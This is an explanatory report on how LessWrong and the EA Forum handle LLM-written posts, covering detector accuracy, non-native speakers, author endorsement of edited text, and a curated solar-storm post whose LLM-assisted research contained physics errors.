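In the 2025 thread, a commenter with a TOEFL score over 90, which indicates good English, described using LLMs to check grammar and technical terms. The ideas and experiences were the commenter's own, but the result might still look AI-written. The commenter argued that a rule against AI style uses language as a filter and blocks good ideas from other cultures.

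The moderator who replied found it sad that non-native speakers would lose a helpful tool, but said that at worst they were back where they had been before LLMs. The team refused to exempt them because of the time it would take to check who qualified, which was also why it refused to exempt disabled writers. Readers often find LLM prose so unpleasant that they stop reading. If the team stopped filtering it, readers would have to downvote the posts themselves, and many would leave.

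Another non-native speaker rejected the complaint, saying that writers could risk some grammatical errors or ask a person to read their draft, and asked the first commenter not to speak for all non-native speakers. On the EA Forum, David T also preferred an author's own thoughts with a few mistakes to a version that mixed in similar ideas from a model. The forum recommends using an LLM to find grammatical errors, and its first policy also let non-native speakers have an LLM redraft a post if they said so at the top.

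LessWrong's 2026 rules partly address the objection. They allow light editing and lightly edited dictation, so someone who has difficulty typing can speak a post, and the team accepts word-for-word translation. The rules help much less when someone needs a model to organize their thoughts into readable prose. That person must put the result in a content block, and if they are new to the site, it will probably be rejected.

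### Alignment research that AI produces

Shortly before the 2026 rules came in, a user objected that they would drive AI-produced alignment research elsewhere. Someone might spend weeks guiding Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a good result, and the label would still group it with careless chatbot output. They would then have to persuade people to read it despite the label. The people best at doing the research might not be the established users whom readers already trust. Academics were reportedly starting to automate the production of papers, and the user wanted LessWrong to encourage them.

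A moderator replied that nothing stops people from publishing research done with LLMs. The moderator was sure that LLMs had done much of the work behind a recent empirical post by Ryan Greenblatt, an established user, and expected their share to grow. The moderator also doubted that models could yet do alignment research on their own, and argued that even if they could, the research would still cost more than paying a human expert to check it and write it up. If that changed, the moderator thought, it would probably change first at the AI companies, and much more than a forum's rules would need rethinking.

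The first part of this reply is convincing when a person understands the research well enough to explain it. It does not help someone whose AI system also writes the paper, unless they rewrite the paper or accept the label. The second part depends on what models could do in early 2026, so it weakens as models improve.

The user also argued that the problem was small. A search of the public moderation page found about 12 manual rejections for LLM writing in six months, while the site accepted 507 posts in February alone. That count excludes automatic rejections, which were the vast majority, so it does not show how much LLM text would appear if the site allowed it unmarked. The user suggested having the detector label posts for readers, so the site would not have to rely on authors' honesty. The user wrote this suggestion in a simple cipher to hide it from weaker LLMs. The EA Forum adopted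 much the same labeling system four months later.

### The factual questions

Laing's wish for direct contact with other people is a matter of values, and better evidence would not change it. Much of the rest of the dispute depends on questions that evidence can answer:

- How reliably can detectors and busy moderators recognize machine prose? LessWrong's automatic rejections and the EA Forum's labels both depend on this.
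- Can authors tell whether they really endorse what a model has written for them? If they can, a signed statement like Nanda's should be enough.
- Is LLM-assisted writing worse than what the same people would write alone, and do votes catch it when it is?
- Do labels mainly discourage careless posts, or do they also drive away good work?

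## What the evidence says about detection, authors' judgment and quality

### How often Pangram accuses human writers

Authors whose posts LessWrong rejects sometimes insist that they used no AI. Ruby wanted to treat them fairly and also hoped to collect a bounty, so in mid-November 2026 Ruby searched for old forum text that Pangram would wrongly flag. Pangram cleared 1,226 pre-2020 passages that Ruby had chosen because they seemed likely to be flagged. They totaled about 598,000 words by 658 authors, and Pangram did not label any of them even AI-assisted. It also cleared 631 passages from 2020 to 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT's release.

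Pangram flagged none of the 1,226 human passages, which rules out a false-positive rate much above 0.24% at the usual 95% confidence level but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.24% of human passages, or about one in 410, a sample of this size would still come out clean about 5% of the time. The limit is a little looser in practice because many of the passages share an author. At 0.24%, Pangram would wrongly flag about one LessWrong author per month of posts.

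The true rate of false accusations is probably lower. According to Ronacher's *Interpreting Pangram* (2026), a paper by Pangram's developers on their method puts it at 0.0041%, or one in about 24,000 human texts, and the rate of missed AI text at 0.34%. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a higher false accusation rate of 0.04%, or one in 2,500, for the version released in May 2026. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested a later version, which flagged none of the fully human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones.

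The number of false positives also depends on which labels count as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives for the label "AI", but many more when it also counted "mixed". Pangram gave Ruby's passages neither label.

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that Pangram flags. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026) instead explains it as the chance that a person wrote a flagged text, which can be a very different number. In Ruby's 2026 samples, Pangram flagged 74% of posts by new users and 6% of posts by established ones. Even at the 0.24% limit, it would wrongly flag at most two or three of every 1,000 posts. Out of 1,000 newcomers' posts it would flag 740, so at most about one flag in 300 would be a mistake. Out of 1,000 posts by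 established users it would flag 60, so up to one flag in 25 would be a mistake. An established user who disputes a flag is therefore more likely to be right than a newcomer who does, even though the detector is equally accurate for both.

The samples are small, so the newcomers' 74% could really be anywhere from about 63% to 82%, but even 63% is far above the 2024 figure. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the slight rise among established users nearly half the time.

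### What old text cannot test

Ruby's passages had been public for years, and Pangram's developers trained it on collections of human writing. VeryFinePrint, who runs a small romance book community and uses Pangram to find unlabeled AI books, points out that such a system might have memorized texts it was trained on. If those included LessWrong's archive, the clean result is weaker evidence that Pangram is accurate on new writing. VeryFinePrint found no false positives in stories posted to the fiction site RoyalRoad before ChatGPT, but those had also been online for years. Recent writing would be a better test, although nobody can be sure a person wrote it.

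Someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a year-old essay, because Pangram had rated one section of about 300 words as 100% AI with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) denies ever publishing anything that an LLM wrote or edited. When deBoer submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. It gave the same verdict on smaller pieces of the suspect section. We have only deBoer's word about how the essay was written, but even if the denial is false, at least one of the confident verdicts on those 300 words must be wrong. Such errors are probably rare, since Ruby's passages had a median length of 320 words and produced none. Still, testing only a suspicious paragraph may give a different result from testing the whole post.

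False flags are a greater risk for people who write in a second language, at least with older detectors. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers used AI to improve the essays, the average rate fell to 11.6%. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* reports that the May 2026 version of Pangram makes fewer such errors than the previous version. Ruby's sample of old LessWrong posts is less informative here, because the people who wrote them were presumably mostly fluent.

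In March 2026 a new member complained in *A letter to the Editor* that detectors often flagged their prose, partly because they had used dashes freely since high school. They argued that LessWrong asks for balanced, well-structured essays and then suspects the people who write them naturally. Ruby's result is good evidence that Pangram doesn't generally have this problem, because old LessWrong posts are full of such prose, but it cannot show whether Pangram was wrong about this writer.

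### Text that a person and a model both worked on

The harder cases involve AI editing, which LessWrong allows if it is light. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on abstracts of academic papers that an LLM had lightly edited. For abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged none of the originals and 64% of the edited versions. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 80% of the edited versions. GPTZero, a rival detector, flagged 38% of the edited versions from the earlier period and 49% from the later one. "Humanizers", tools that reword AI text to escape detection, reduced detection of fully AI-written text to almost nothing. The study concludes that honest editing currently carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion.

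These percentages do not carry over directly to LessWrong, because an abstract is short and a model asked to refine one may change several sentences in a row, which Habryka would call heavy editing. Still, the percentages suggest that an author could follow the rule on light editing and have a post rejected automatically. Ronacher similarly writes that people who use an LLM as a writing assistant often find that Pangram rates their posts as 100% AI, even though the posts don't feel that way to them.

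Pangram can also miss heavy AI use. Four of Neel Nanda's LLM-assisted posts, some only lightly edited, scored 0.0 on the site's detector, according to LessWrong's 2026 thread. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram missed 33 of 105 articles from websites known for AI content, although the study could only assume that AI had written all of them. Humanized or carefully edited posts would be among the 26% of newcomers' posts that Pangram did not flag, so the true share with AI text may be higher than 74%.

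Schnell separates three tasks that people often confuse: judging whether a text resembles machine writing, working out what process produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. Pangram judges resemblance, but LessWrong's 2026 definition of LLM output concerns how the text was produced. A detector can therefore recognize machine prose very well without establishing whether an author broke the rule.

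*Frontier models need only one text* is more relevant to the forum's disputes because it separates who had the ideas from who wrote the prose. Pangram correctly classified 96.0% of texts in which a person had written up an AI's ideas, which LessWrong allows. The study did not score Pangram on human ideas in AI prose, the combination that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel described in the NATO post and that LessWrong's users argue about most.

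### The predictions made in 2025

When LessWrong announced its first policy, several people expected detection to fail soon. One commenter thought that recognizing the best models' prose would get "much more difficult" during 2025, because OpenAI and Google had started to fix the typical chatbot style. A moderator had already found it a lot harder in the previous month or two, and thought that within months a few minutes might no longer be enough to tell AI writing from human writing. Anders Lindström guessed that detection would be very difficult or impossible in 12 to 24 months, a period that ends in spring 2027.

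These predictions have so far been wrong about software. The best detectors in late 2026 catch nearly all text that comes straight from a model, and they rarely flag human writing. General-purpose models are also getting better at detection. *Frontier models need only one text* found a correlation of 0.94 between a model's general capability and its accuracy at identifying who supplied the ideas and the prose. A 2025 reply to Lindström said that by the time the policy stopped making sense, AI moderation tools might be more powerful too.

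The predictions were more accurate for human readers, but the evidence is thin. Eight months after the moderator's warning, Habryka could still point to 12 obviously AI-written posts posted in half a day. But moderators can only count the posts they notice, and Kave had read Buck's post without realizing that an LLM had helped write it. By May 2026 the EA Forum's moderators considered LLM writing "increasingly difficult to detect". LessWrong's growing reliance on Pangram fits that view, though the number of submissions would be reason enough to automate.

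Someone in the 2025 thread suggested publishing unlabeled chunks of human and AI text and asking readers to tell them apart, as the blogger Scott Alexander had done with pictures. Another user had posted an LLM-written critique as an experiment in March 2023, and it received some upvotes. That shows only that such a text could get past some readers. The proposed test would also show how often readers mistake human writing for AI writing.

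### Whether authors know what they endorse

Nanda's proposed declaration works only if authors can tell whether they really stand by an LLM-assisted text, and the moderators thought many can't. Someone in the 2026 thread asked how experienced users compared with newcomers, and was told that experienced users made fewer mistakes but still made them "too frequently". The questioner said this matched their own experience. They had never noticed a good post that relied heavily on an LLM, which they found strange because writing one didn't seem like it should be hard.

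Other users reported the opposite. One dictates posts in full, has Claude clean up the transcript, and edits the result. Two-thirds of the way through a long series written this way, they had not noticed Claude adding or dropping any points. They may well be right, but their report can't settle the question, because an author who had overlooked such changes would say the same. RobertM thought such changes were easy to overlook because people's eyes slide over typical LLM prose.

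The moderators' account has a similar weakness. They have read far more of these posts than anyone else, so their impression deserves some weight, but they didn't say how many declarations they had examined or how many turned out to be wrong. They are also more likely to notice an LLM-assisted post when it is bad, because a good one may pass as human writing. They sometimes misjudge what an author meant, too. Kave, for example, doubted a strong phrase in Katalina Hernandez's post, but she had written that phrase herself.

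A fair test of whether authors misjudge their LLM-edited text would compare an author's draft with the edited version, pick out the sentences whose meaning had changed, and ask the author to defend them without saying which ones had changed. It would also need a control group of authors who had edited their own drafts, since people publish careless sentences without LLMs too. Until someone does this, the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

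The labeling rule may improve authors' judgment a little. One user wrote that having to work out how much of a sentence was theirs and how much was Claude's helped them think clearly.

### A curated post with unreliable facts

Even an author who means every sentence can be wrong. In *solar storms*, posted on 8 March 2026, croissanthology (2026) warned that a very large solar storm could destroy many of the giant transformers on which power grids depend. Replacements take two to four years to build. The post recommended a device that blocks the harmful currents and costs about half a million dollars per unit. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, meaning they chose it for special promotion. In the closing credits, croissanthology thanks Claude Opus 4.6 for much of the research and an automated tool for last-minute fact-checking.

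Jeffrey Heninger, who had worked on plasma physics in fusion research, first criticized a diagram the author had made with Gemini. It showed the Earth's magnetic field as a sphere, which is impossible, and put electric currents in the wrong parts of the atmosphere. Heninger then sent the post to Jason Derr, a space plasma physicist, and reported that "the plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong." The post confused storms on the Sun with storms in the Earth's magnetic field. It treated the direction of an arriving magnetic field as pure chance, although scientists can partly predict it, and mentioned only one of several suitable warning satellites. Heninger agreed that solar activity can seriously affect power grids, and did not claim expertise on the rest of the post.

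In the comments on *solar storms*, Gwern argued that if amateurs could find serious mistakes in the parts that were easiest to check, the harder parts deserved no trust, and that correcting individual mistakes would not fix the process that had produced them. Gwern wanted experts to approve the post before LessWrong featured it. A defender replied that an LLM had written almost none of the text, though most of the facts probably came from LLM research. The defender did not know how many of those facts the author had checked, but saw little difference between this and taking facts from newspaper articles. Another user disagreed, because newspapers have fact-checkers and reputations to protect, and readers can anticipate reporters' errors better than an LLM's.

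The author admitted knowing almost nothing about the subject at the start. They doubted that using Google would have led to fewer errors, and thought the real mistake was not emailing any experts. They added a warning at the top of the post and promised to revise it after consulting experts. The warning was still there in mid-November. A moderator who had defended curating the post later thought it contained more errors than they would have wanted, and that they might not endorse the choice in hindsight. The moderator still believed the main argument was sound and that most complaints about the LLM research missed the point.

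LessWrong's 2026 rules would not have stopped this post, because they allow LLM research and Pangram examines only the wording. The 2025 policy required authors to leave out anything they had not verified. The 2026 definition has no such requirement, so on paper the new rules are looser about facts, even though they are stricter about prose. Moderators could not have enforced the old requirement, though, without checking the physics themselves.

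Under the announcement of the 2026 rules, one user said they cared more about whether facts came from an LLM than about who had written the sentences. They proposed labeling LLM-supplied facts that nobody had independently checked. Someone replied that relying on such facts was ordinary bad research, no different from trusting a poor source found through Google. The first user agreed that a false statement is false wherever it comes from, but thought that many authors overestimate LLMs and so make more confident mistakes than before. The label would help with honest authors who know what they haven't checked, but less with those who trust the model's answer and consider the matter verified.

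One post cannot show how often LLM research goes wrong, especially since people discussed this one because its research had gone wrong. Posts that people research themselves contain errors too, apparently including the NATO post.

The solar storms case offers some support for the testimony argument. One reader had taken the confident style as a sign of expertise. When readers asked what the author had known and checked, the author answered candidly and removed a weak claim about the cost of Chinese industrial espionage. But these exchanges happened after LessWrong had recommended the post, and it took a physicist to find the worst errors.

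### Which arguments depend on weak models

The argument from quality is the most likely to weaken, as Raemon acknowledged. As LLM writing improves, automatic rejection will exclude more good posts, because the detector responds to machine style regardless of the content's worth. However, the rejected newcomers may not be using models at their best. Someone who asks a strong model to confirm a bad theory can still submit a bad post that is more fluently written.

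Better research tools would also make errors like those in *solar storms* less common, but readers would still need a way to tell a well-checked post from a badly checked one. Gwern suggested treating the prompt as the publication, so that readers could rerun the research with a model they trust and compare the results. This approach would become more useful as models improved.

Some of the arguments get stronger as models improve. A moderator distrusted authors' declarations "especially as LLMs get smarter and more persuasive", because an author can more easily accept a persuasive draft without noticing that it claims more than they believe. Better chatbots also reduce readers' need for anyone to post chatbot answers. RobertM's narrower version of the testimony argument does not depend on how good the models are.
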